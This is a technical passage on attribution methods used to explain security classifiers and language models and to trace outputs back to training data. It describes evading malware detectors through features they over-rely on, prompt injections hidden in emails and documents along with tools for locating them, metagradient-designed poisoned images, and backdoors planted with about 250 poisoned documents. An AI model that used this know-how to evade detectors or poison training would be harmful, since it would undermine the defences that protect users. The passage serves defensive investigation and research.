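Cylance had the network, the training data and years to examine them, but outsiders were the first to find that the network relied too heavily on certain inputs. Skylight Cyber argues that anyone who truly understands which features a model uses could fool it consistently. Its researchers, who said they were not AI experts, did not need a full explanation of the network. They only needed to find one group of inputs that strongly affected its output and was easy to add to a file.

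In *Blackbox Interpretability*, a 2019 talk at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, Ellison and Stewart of Microsoft warned that attackers can use interpretability to find weak spots in a detector. A "black box" method works from a model's inputs and outputs, without access to its parameters. They also proposed that defenders use the same methods to notice when attackers have discovered which features matter. In the invented example, a defender who scored the inputs of recently approved files might find the same five game phrases deciding the verdict on hundreds of programs unrelated to the game. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) develops a related idea, using input attribution after a successful evasion to identify the features responsible.

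Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine a model before release, see files from many customers, and change the model. But an attacker needs only one weakness, and if the product is installed on customers' computers, an attacker can search for it in private for as long as they like. Microsoft therefore keeps many of its models on its own servers, so attackers have to test their files where the company can watch.

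Restricting access makes an attack harder but does not remove the over-reliance. In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center issued a general warning about networks trained by gradient descent. It wrote that attackers with more access need less effort to fool a model, but that some attacks succeed with only minor or indirect interaction. CERT knew of no specific practical solution. The best-tested defence was adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. This makes attacks significantly harder but does not guarantee safety, so CERT also advised companies to keep other defences around the model.

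## Measuring which inputs drove a decision

Skylight Cyber's researchers guessed that text from a game might affect the decisions of Cylance's network, and then tried it. An engineer who has the network can instead score every input at once with one of the many methods of input attribution. These methods often give different scores for the same decision. Some of the differences are errors, but others arise because the methods measure different things.

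### One small network, several answers

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 if a file contains a different sign of malware and 0 if not. The unit computes h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and the network outputs f = 1 − h. A file with neither sign scores 0, and a file with one or both scores 1. The file under investigation has both.

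The most direct method is to remove an input and measure how much the output changes. Removing either sign alone leaves the file's score at 1, so this method gives each sign an importance of 0.

Gradient times input scores each input by multiplying its value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. In a linear model, the score is exactly what the input contributed. Here 1 − x₁ − x₂ is −1, so h is zero, and a small change to either input leaves it at zero. Both gradients are therefore 0, which makes both scores 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) warns that gradients can mislead in this way.

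Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units before it, and so on back to the inputs. The total is meant to stay the same at every layer. In the example, h is 0, so it receives no share to divide between the inputs. Both inputs score 0 again, and the whole output is attributed to the constant 1 in the formula for f. These scores match those from gradient times input, as they do in any network whose nonlinear functions are made of straight pieces, as max(0, z) is.

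*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which gets around the flat spot by comparing each activation the file produces with the one a reference input produces. Credit can then pass back through a unit even if its gradient is zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also starts from a reference, called the baseline. For an image, this could be an entirely black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

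IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. With a baseline of zero, the path in the example runs through the points (α, α), where f = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). The derivative of the output with respect to each input is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. It averages 0.5, and each input moves a distance of 1, so each scores 0.5.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. The score of input i is

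φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The example has two orders. x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.5. x₂ also averages 0.5.

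Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline (here, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0). Completeness does not show which method is right. The original argument for integrated gradients was that only this method met a short list of reasonable requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves similar results from different lists, so the choice of method depends partly on which requirements an engineer finds convincing.

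Exact Shapley values are impractical for most systems, since a detector with 135 features has more than 10⁴⁰ sets of features to try. SHAP, the usual software, estimates them from a sample. LIME also works from samples. It switches off inputs at random, records the outputs and fits a linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the scores. If LIME tried all four combinations in the example and weighted them equally, each input would score 0.5. It normally gives more weight to combinations close to the original, which lowers the scores here because the output changes only at the combination farthest from the original.

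Suppose an attacker can remove one of the two signs but not the other without breaking the malware. Removing it leaves the score at 1, so the zeros from the removal and gradient methods are correct for this attacker, and an engineer who took 0.5 to mean that the attacker could halve the score would be wrong. But if an attacker can remove both signs, the score drops to 0 and the file gets through. An engineer relying on the zeros might then wrongly conclude that neither sign needs protecting. No single list of scores covers both attackers, so the engineer has to decide what an attacker could change and then test those changes together.

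### Six methods on four security systems

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six methods on the kinds of systems that security engineers maintain. Five were integrated gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and plain gradients not multiplied by the input. The sixth was LEMNA, which was designed for security and fits a mixture of several linear models instead of one. The study is now dated. Its networks had four to six layers, and none was a language model.

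The group rebuilt four published systems:

- Drebin+ detects Android malware from features such as the permissions an app requests.
- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, such as the number of fonts.
- DAMD detects Android malware from the raw instructions of an app, of which there can be more than 500,000.
- VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, 50 tokens at a time.

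To test accuracy, the group removed the features that a method ranked highest and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its original answer. A good explanation should also be sparse, because an analyst cannot read thousands of features. The other criteria were specific to security. A method should give a usable explanation for every input, give the same one each time, finish in a reasonable time and resist attack. The table gives averages over the four systems. Lower scores are better for accuracy, and higher scores are better for sparsity. Overlap is the share of top features that stayed the same between runs.

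| Method | Accuracy | Sparsity | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% | 0.2 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% | 4.8 |

The methods that use the network's parameters did better overall, though LIME, which needs only outputs, was slightly more accurate than plain gradients. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP rely on random samples, so running one of them twice on the same file would give mostly different top features. On DAMD, which has very large inputs, the top features overlapped by 4% or less between runs.

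These three methods also failed to explain many decisions. They switch features off, which easily changes a verdict from malicious to harmless but almost never from harmless to malicious. If every variant gets the same verdict, there is nothing to fit a model to. By the group's criterion, this affected about 66% of files for Drebin+ and 45% for DAMD. SHAP gave one harmless app a score of zero for every feature. This is a problem for anyone investigating missed malware, because the detector has classified those files as harmless.

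None of the methods was robust, and an attacker can manipulate an explanation as well as an output.

Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and LRP. Their accuracy test suits integrated gradients, at least with a baseline of zero, because they removed features in three of the four systems by setting them to zero, and integrated gradients measures the difference between a file and the baseline. Still, the advantage over the sampling methods was large.

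Outsiders who cannot see a network's parameters could use LIME, or they could train an imitation on the network's answers and explain the imitation. In a test of the second approach with LRP, about 70% of the top ten features matched the original network's for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. These matches were better than those from the sampling methods, but an auditor would still see three or more wrong features out of ten.

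*SoK* (2022), a later review that tested explanation methods on three security applications, also found methods such as integrated gradients effective, but it found the explanations hard to act on.

### Shortcuts in the training data

The four rebuilt systems were between 90.8% and 99.4% accurate on their original datasets. The explanations showed that all four achieved this accuracy partly by relying on features that had little or nothing to do with security.

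Mimicus+ relied heavily on whether a PDF contained JavaScript. About 6% of the harmless files did, compared with 88% of the malicious ones. JavaScript is a sensible thing to look for, but an attacker who avoids or disguises it might get past the detector. The network also used the number of boxes in US letter size, which can hardly indicate an attack. Features for fonts and titles were among the strongest signs of a harmless file. One title feature appeared in 68.6% of harmless files and 4.8% of malicious ones, probably because criminals seldom bother to add a title, though they could do so in seconds.

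Drebin+ treated an app as harmless if it used the touchscreen, appeared in the phone's launcher and had permission to use the internet. Malicious apps often do all of these things too. The features it used to identify malicious apps were much better. They included permission to send text messages, which some malware uses to run up charges on premium numbers.

An explanation of VulDeePecker's output can look right and be wrong. In one example, the code copied 100 characters into a space for 50, and integrated gradients highlighted these numbers. The system replaces numbers with generic placeholders before the network receives the code, so the network could not have compared the two sizes, although an analyst would naturally conclude that it had. In other cases, the explanations highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs.

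The group also found a case where a model relied on relevant evidence. For DAMD, the explanations picked out a sequence of instructions that appeared in every sample of one malware family and belonged to the part of the malware that intercepts texts and phone calls.

In each case a person had to recognise the shortcut. Integrated gradients gave the JavaScript feature and the US letter feature the same kind of score, and only someone who knew how criminals use PDFs could tell which one made sense.

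Newer systems have the same problem. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines the data developers use to train language models to resist prompt injection. Phrases like "ignore instructions" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones. The attacks also tend to come at the end of the text, and tasks that mention security are overrepresented among them. The model learns these patterns because they reduce the training loss, so it refuses harmless text that contains the phrases and obeys attacks that avoid them. An engineer could look for the mistaken refusals by taking a harmless message that the model refused and checking whether one phrase accounts for most of the decision.

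### Later evaluations

The criteria have remained useful longer than the results. According to *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a more recent evaluation, E-XAI, applied the same six criteria to network intrusion detection systems.

Methods that rely on random sampling still give inconsistent results. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) compares explanation methods on malware, phishing and network attacks. Integrated gradients gave the same top ten features on both runs, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA did not. The slowest method, xNIDS, took about two hours on network intrusion detection. Occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input, did best in a test of removing features.

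Perfect repeatability can also be a bad sign. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, noticed that attribution methods test a neural network on traffic that could not exist. An altered version of a connection might have TCP-only flags when the connection does not use TCP, or an average packet size above the maximum. The neural network's outputs on impossible traffic don't affect what it does in practice, but they do affect the explanation. The group proved that if a method uses only valid traffic, two neural networks that agree on all valid traffic will get the same explanation. Otherwise, their explanations may differ.

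The group then compared ordinary LIME with a version that corrects each variant to obey the rules, using three types of model on four datasets. In six of the 12 comparisons, ordinary LIME chose the same top features every time, while the corrected version's average overlap was only 0.575. The corrected version also draws its samples differently, so the drop is not entirely due to the rules, but an engineer who had trusted ordinary LIME's perfect score would have been overconfident.

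The methods also disagreed with each other. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs was 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the dataset. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because many pairs explained different models. But LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 even when explaining the same neural network on the same dataset, so features that one ranked highly tended to rank slightly lower in the other.

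The methods' ranking also changed. SHAP was the least accurate in the 2019 study, but for neural networks it came first in the 2026 study, ahead of integrated gradients, with LIME last. The two studies used different measures of accuracy. Warnecke and colleagues mostly set features to zero and measured how far the model's score fell, while El-Mahmoud and colleagues replaced features with their averages and checked whether the changes in output matched the importance scores. An engineer choosing a method should probably ignore general rankings and run a test that resembles the intended use.

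For language models, a test can also favour a method just because it keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected amount. The adjusted tests show that some methods identify a small set of tokens that is enough to produce the output, while others spread their scores over nearly all the tokens.

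### Do the scores describe the model?

Barez and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's trained parameters with random numbers and compared the explanations before and after. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a faithful explanation should change completely. Plain gradients passed the test, but some popular variants produced nearly the same picture. These variants mostly traced the edges in the image, which looked convincing because people expect a classifier to rely on an object's edges. Other researchers altered the input in a way that had no effect on the model and found that some methods' scores changed anyway. These tests are easy to run and can expose a bad method, but passing them does not prove that a method is good.

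*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason for the failures. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes to the input, while people want to know the effects of large ones, such as deleting a word. Methods that do make large changes produce inputs unlike the training data, so the model's response to them may not reflect how it handles ordinary text.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more serious limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when the features do not interact, each feature's score is what it would be if the model used that feature alone.

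Suppose two detectors each take a single input x, the baseline is x = 0, and the file being explained has x = 1. Detector A's suspicion score is 0.5x. Detector B's rises to 0.6 at x = 0.8, then falls to 0.5 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 for the file, so any method that satisfies completeness must give x an attribution of 0.5 in both cases. But if an attacker increases x slightly, A's score rises and B's falls, and neither the attacker nor the defender can tell from the attribution which detector is in use.

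Linearity extends the argument to one input among many. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that if a type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are, then any attribution can occur with any behaviour near the input. Without further assumptions about the data or the training, these scores are not guaranteed to beat random guessing at two common tasks. One is predicting whether increasing a feature will raise or lower the output. The other is detecting whether the model responds to a feature at all, which an engineer looking for shortcuts wants to know.

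A theorem about every possible model might not matter for the models that training produces. To check, the group trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data but were no better than guessing on images.

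This finding can be reconciled with the 2019 study, which recommended integrated gradients, because Warnecke and colleagues removed features altogether, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues asked about modest changes around the actual input. Integrated gradients is much better suited to measuring the effect of removing a feature than the effect of changing it slightly, which is all some evaders can do.

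Tests inside language models provide similar evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 116 internal features of a model, then alters each one to see how the output changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were moderately good at predicting how much a feature mattered, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.28, but could not reliably predict whether it would push the output up or down.

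*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to features that carry much the same information. Mimicus+ has two features that both count JavaScript, and a detector could rely on either. If an engineer trains the detector twice, one version may rely mainly on the first feature and the other on the second, with equally good results. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to change between them, and the only way to keep it stable is not to rank one feature above the other. This is usually acceptable for security, since an engineer can treat the two as a group and ask what happens if an attacker changes both.

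Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would show whether a model responds to a 5% change in ten features, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real response. This assumes that the output never changes too abruptly, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Attribution is still useful for choosing which ten features to test. If it points to a shortcut, the engineer can confirm it by changing the feature, but a low score is not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

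### Finding an injected instruction

Prompt injection can produce a case much like the small network with two inputs. Suppose the hidden instruction to open a salary file had been in two emails instead of one. If an investigator deleted either copy alone and ran the request again, the assistant would still open the file, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither email was responsible.

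In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They hid a malicious instruction five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words, split each document into 100-word passages and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the output. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, added methods that use attention. Precision is the share of the chosen passages that contained some of the injected text.

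| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6% | 9 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 192 |
| Shapley values, five random orders | 68% | 456 |
| LIME | 72% | 411 |
| Average attention | 77% | 2 |
| Each passage on its own | 94% | 4 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 |

Removing one passage failed because other copies of the instruction remained. Giving the model each passage on its own worked very well because any one copy was enough for the attack to work, but this method fails when an attack needs two texts together. In one test, the first text gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea" and the second told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. Testing passages individually identified only 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM identified 95%.

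Shapley values handle both cases in principle, but five random orders were too few. With 20 orders their precision rose to 95%, but each output took about half an hour. TracLLM saves time by scoring large groups of passages, discarding the groups that matter least and splitting the rest until only single passages remain.

The result for attention is relevant to the 2019 dispute over whether attention shares explain what a model does. Jain and Wallace reported that the shares often did not match gradient-based scores, and that very different shares could produce nearly the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on how one defines explanation, and that the alternative shares did not prove attention useless.

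A position can receive a large share of the attention and still have little effect if its value vector is small or later layers make little use of it. In the AttnTrace experiments, much of the attention went to punctuation such as full stops. The shares also have to add up to 1, so five copies of an instruction split the attention and each looks less important than a single copy would. AttnTrace reduces the first problem by averaging attention over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most. For the second, it repeats the calculation on 30 random selections of the passages, so that fewer copies appear together.

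Attention can help find an attack even if it does not explain the output. AttnTrace had no access to the attention inside commercial models such as GPT-5, so it gave the document and GPT-5's answer to Llama 3.1, a small open model, and used Llama's attention instead. Llama's attention cannot be a faithful account of what GPT-5 computed, but it still located 92% of the malicious passages when each document contained three injected instructions. After AttnTrace deleted the five highest-scoring passages from each document and ran GPT-5 again, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero. Microsoft's 2026 scanner for backdoors also uses attention, because triggers cause unusual attention patterns.

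## Following gradient descent back from one output

After someone changes the label on its first training message, the small spam filter gives each link too little weight. The cause lies in training, so an engineer cannot find it by scoring the links in a later message. Training is a sequence of calculations, so an engineer who has all the data and can repeat every step can, in principle, work out how much each training example contributed to any output. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculated these contributions almost exactly for an image classifier and for the fine-tuning of a language model with two billion parameters.

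### The effect of one example

Give each training example i an importance wᵢ, which multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets every importance to 1, and an importance of 0 leaves the example out. If θₜ stands for all the parameters after t updates, η for the step size (or learning rate) and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i, one update of gradient descent is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

The sum covers the examples in the current batch, and ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) is the gradient of example i's loss at the current parameters.

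Now suppose that one example, k, becomes slightly more important. Let rₜ be the rate at which θₜ changes with wₖ. Differentiating the update gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ − η∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

The last term is the direct effect of example k, and it appears only when k is in the batch. The other term carries earlier effects forward. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Hₜ is the Hessian, a table of the rates at which the batch's gradient changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian appears because an example that has moved the parameters also changes every gradient computed afterwards. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give the same rule in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* with the signs reversed, since they reduce an example's importance instead of raising it.

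The rate r starts at zero. Applying the rule over a training run of m updates gives

rₘ = −η Σ (I − ηHₘ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηHₜ₊₁) ∇ℓₖ(θₜ)

This sum covers every step t at which example k was in the batch. Each gradient in the sum is multiplied by one factor of (I − ηH) for every later step, including steps that did not use example k. To find the effect on an output, an engineer multiplies rₘ by the gradient of that output with respect to the final parameters.

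With honest labels, the spam filter's first update raised a by 0.096 and b by 0.12. If the second training message is identical to the first, the factor for the second update is a two-by-two table with 0.784 and 0.716 on the diagonal and −0.096 in the other two places. Multiplying the first update by this table leaves 0.064 for a and 0.077 for b. About a third of the first message's effect is gone because it raised the score, which made the error on the second message smaller. Because of the −0.096 entries, the result for a depends partly on the earlier change to b.

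### Why no single update holds the reason

The whole sum can be written out for a model with one parameter, θ, which estimates the average of 1, 2 and 9. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so the gradient is θ − z and the Hessian is 1. Every batch contains all three numbers, each with a weight of one third. With a step size of 0.5, each update multiplies the effects of earlier updates by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Starting from 0, three updates take θ to 2, then 3, then 3.5. The table shows the effect of the 9.

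| Update | θ beforehand | Push from the 9 | What remains after update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is 1.96. The first update, from the 9, was the largest but contributes least to this result, and after 20 updates its contribution would have shrunk to about 0.000003. An investigator who looked for the largest update would pick the wrong one.

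As a deep network trains with a small step size, the change that one example made to the parameters shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards, persists where the loss is flat and grows where the loss curves downwards. That change also depends on where all the earlier examples had left the parameters, so the same document could have a different effect if it appeared a day earlier in training. The reason for an output is spread over the whole run, and removing one update would change the effect of all the updates after it.

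### The influence function as a shortcut

The sum requires the parameters at every step, whereas influence functions need only the final ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces the method to robust statistics in the 1970s and its use in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang.

The derivation assumes that training has found the lowest point of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. Add a small extra amount ε of example k's loss. The lowest point moves, but the gradient at the new one must also be zero, which means that H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓₖ = 0. Therefore

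dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ)

Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the parameters is H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ)/n.

The long sum reduces to the same formula if the parameters have stopped changing. Every factor is then identical, and η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] adds up to H⁻¹. In the example, 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.

When θ has settled at the average, 4, the gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The influence formula predicts that removing the 9 will change θ by −5/3, or about −1.67. The actual change is −2.5, because the average of the remaining points, 1 and 2, is 1.5. The formula underestimates the effect by a third, even in this simple case.

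It does so because it measures the slope at full importance and extends it in a straight line. There, θ falls at a rate of 1.67 as the 9 loses importance. The rate rises to 3.75 by the time the 9 has gone, because the other two numbers make up a growing share of the total. For an average of n numbers, the prediction is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the error shrinks with more data, and with 1,000 numbers the prediction is only 0.1% too small.

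Deep networks have nearly the opposite problem. One document among billions is a small change, but the other assumptions fail.

| Assumption | Average of 1, 2 and 9 | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has one lowest point | Holds | Fails |
| Training reached it | Holds after enough updates | Usually fails |
| The loss curves upwards in every direction | Holds | Usually fails |
| The result depends only on the data | Holds | Fails, since starting values and data order matter |
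| The change in importance is small | Fails | Usually holds for a single example |

If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse. The usual remedy is to replace H with an approximation that never curves downwards and add a constant to it (damping). This makes the calculation possible but changes the answer. Adding 0.5 to the Hessian in the example would shrink the prediction from −1.67 to −1.11. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that such repairs move the result away from the effect of removing an example, which the method is supposed to estimate. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), the quantity that practical influence calculations track can still be meaningful, but an investigator should not read it as the result of retraining.

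Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the long sum approaches the influence function even if the loss has many low points, as long as the step size shrinks suitably and the parameters settle into one of those points. Some other technical conditions apply, and the formula still misses any effect in flat directions. In a small test on predicting the strength of concrete, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. These results make it less surprising that influence functions sometimes work on deep networks, but they give less reason to trust them on a large model whose developer stops training well before the parameters settle.

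The Hessian is also too large to compute in full. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it has about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries. One approximation, LiSSA, adds up the first terms of the series above and often needs thousands of them. Another, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables.

### One model or the average model

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting parameters and data order are random. This makes it unclear what "the effect of an example" means. If removing a document lowers a score by 0.01 on average, but the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, an engineer would need about 200 runs with the document and 200 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error.

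Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of any prediction into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the average result over many runs, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variation between runs, which no attribution to data can explain. They remove the second part by fixing all randomness in training, including the starting parameters and data order. The question then becomes how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which has an exact answer.

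That is normally what an incident investigator wants to know, since one particular model caused the incident. But a score from one run can mislead a developer who is deciding whether to drop a dataset before the next training run, because the next run will involve new random choices. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two other gradient-based estimates, TracIn and TRAK, give inconsistent scores when the data arrives in a different order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend predicting the whole spread of results. They found examples whose removal barely changed a model's average outputs but did change how much the outputs varied between runs. A method that uses only averages would rank those examples as unimportant.

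### Running training backwards

A metagradient is a gradient taken through the whole training run, with respect to a setting chosen before training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses metagradients to choose data and step sizes. If the setting is how much each training example counts, the metagradient is exactly the set of effects in the long sum.

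Calculating that sum forwards requires a separate r for every training example. Calculating it backwards handles all the examples at once. The procedure starts with v, the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the final parameters. At each update, from last to first, it does two things:

- It adds −η∇ℓᵢ(θₜ) · v to the score of every example in the batch.
- It replaces v with (I − ηHₜ)v.

In the three-number example, v starts at 1 and halves at each step, so the 9 contributes 1.00, 0.58 and 0.38, the same figures as before in reverse order. The same pass gives scores of −0.38 for the 1 and −0.08 for the 2. This is backpropagation applied to training itself, and as in ordinary backpropagation, the computer never has to write out the Hessian.

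Following gradient descent back from one output requires the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Storing them all is impractical. Copies for the first 71,000 batches of Pythia's training would take up about 5.9 petabytes, at three four-byte numbers per parameter (the parameter itself and two running averages that a typical training procedure keeps).

REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues developed, saves a few training states and recalculates the rest. It divides training into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then divides the last segment into k smaller ones, and repeats this until the segments are short enough to hold in memory. After working backwards through one segment, it deletes those states and rebuilds the segment before it. For m updates, storage grows roughly as k × logₖ(m), and the algorithm runs the training 1 + logₖ(m) times.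 With 1,024 updates, k = 2 requires about 20 saved states and 11 runs, while k = 32 requires about 64 saved states and three runs.

Each rerun must reproduce the original states, so the developer must fix the data order, any random changes to the data, and every other source of randomness.

Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training procedures often produce metagradients that are infinite or that change wildly after a tiny change in the data. Even when computed exactly, such metagradients are almost useless for predicting what would happen if an example were missing. They looked for "metasmooth" procedures, in which doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles its effect. Wider networks, a smaller final output and a different placement of the layers that rescale activations all helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom mention the simpler fix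 of training for a few hundred updates first and starting the analysis from there. Examples are then not scored for their effect during those early updates.

A company has to plan for this before training, because it can't make a finished training run smooth after a security incident. It could train a smooth version and trace that instead, but the scores would describe the new model rather than the one that failed.

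Attackers can use metagradients too. Engstrom and colleagues used them to design poisoned images that cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack reduced it only to 91%.

### How accurate MAGIC is

MAGIC uses REPLAY to calculate how changing each training example's importance would affect one output, then predicts the result of removing a group of examples by adding up their effects. Ilyas and Engstrom removed many random subsets, each 1% of the training data, one at a time. They retrained the model after each removal with everything else fixed and compared the real loss on a test example with the prediction. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and real losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model, it was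 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance. Unlike the other methods, MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately. Its accuracy fell as the removed group grew to 20% of the data, the largest size tested.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the fine-tuning of GPT-2, an older language model, using their own open-source version of MAGIC. Its correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.39 for a method that uses a few saved copies of the model and 0.26 for EK-FAC. They also fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to hazardous biology, and traced its performance on a biosecurity test to individual tokens. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

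These results are impressive, but all three experiments traced only fine-tuning, not the much longer training on web text that came before it. For the two larger models, the developers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so far fewer parameters were trained than the models' sizes suggest. The experiments don't show that anyone could trace an output of a large language model through its entire training. The library does offer a more efficient way to run the replay, in which computation grows only in proportion to the length of training and storage grows with the square root of that length.

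MAGIC also has the problem shown by the average of 1, 2 and 9. It computes the exact slope, so once θ has settled it would predict −1.67 too. Adding up the slopes of many examples makes the problem worse if the examples do the same job. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) warns that adding can work well when examples are removed at random but badly when the removed examples are closely related.

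Poisoned documents are closely related examples. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor and 250 were enough. If the backdoor would still work without a few of the 250, removing any one of them would change very little, and the sum of the 250 individual effects could be far smaller than the effect of removing them all. MAGIC's published tests would not reveal this, since a random 1% of the training data would include only two or three of the poisoned documents. The individual scores might still rank the poisoned documents above the others, which is often all an investigator needs.

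### Tracing many outputs at once

MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each output. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that this takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is low by the field's standards for a single output, and on the image classifier the older methods took 20 to 100 times as long as training. But the older methods need about the same compute however many outputs they trace, while MAGIC would need the equivalent of at least 1,500 training runs to trace 500 outputs. Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their tests on language models for this reason. MAGIC suits problems with one clear measure of success. *GUILD* (2026), for instance, uses it to score the recorded demonstrations from which a robot learns.

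*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by tracing mixtures of outputs. If the backward pass starts from the sum of two outputs' gradients, it returns the sum of their scores. An extra forward pass then measures how closely each output's scores match the mixture's.

Suppose one output has scores of 2, 0 and 1 for three training examples, and another has 4, 0 and 2. Tracing their sum gives 6, 0 and 3. The forward pass would show that the first output accounts for a third of this mixture and the second for two thirds, so one trace recovers both lists exactly. This works because the two outputs depend on the training data in the same proportions. If the second output's scores were 0, 3 and 0, the mixture would be 2, 3 and 1, and the method would estimate the first output's scores as about 0.7, 1.1 and 0.4, giving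 the largest score to the second example, which had no effect on that output.

The group developed two ways of choosing mixtures. MAGE recovers all the scores as closely as possible, and SPELL aims to predict the effects of removing data equally well for every output. The table gives rank correlations for 500 outputs after removing a random 1% of the data. The language model has 92 million parameters, and again only its fine-tuning was traced.

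| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
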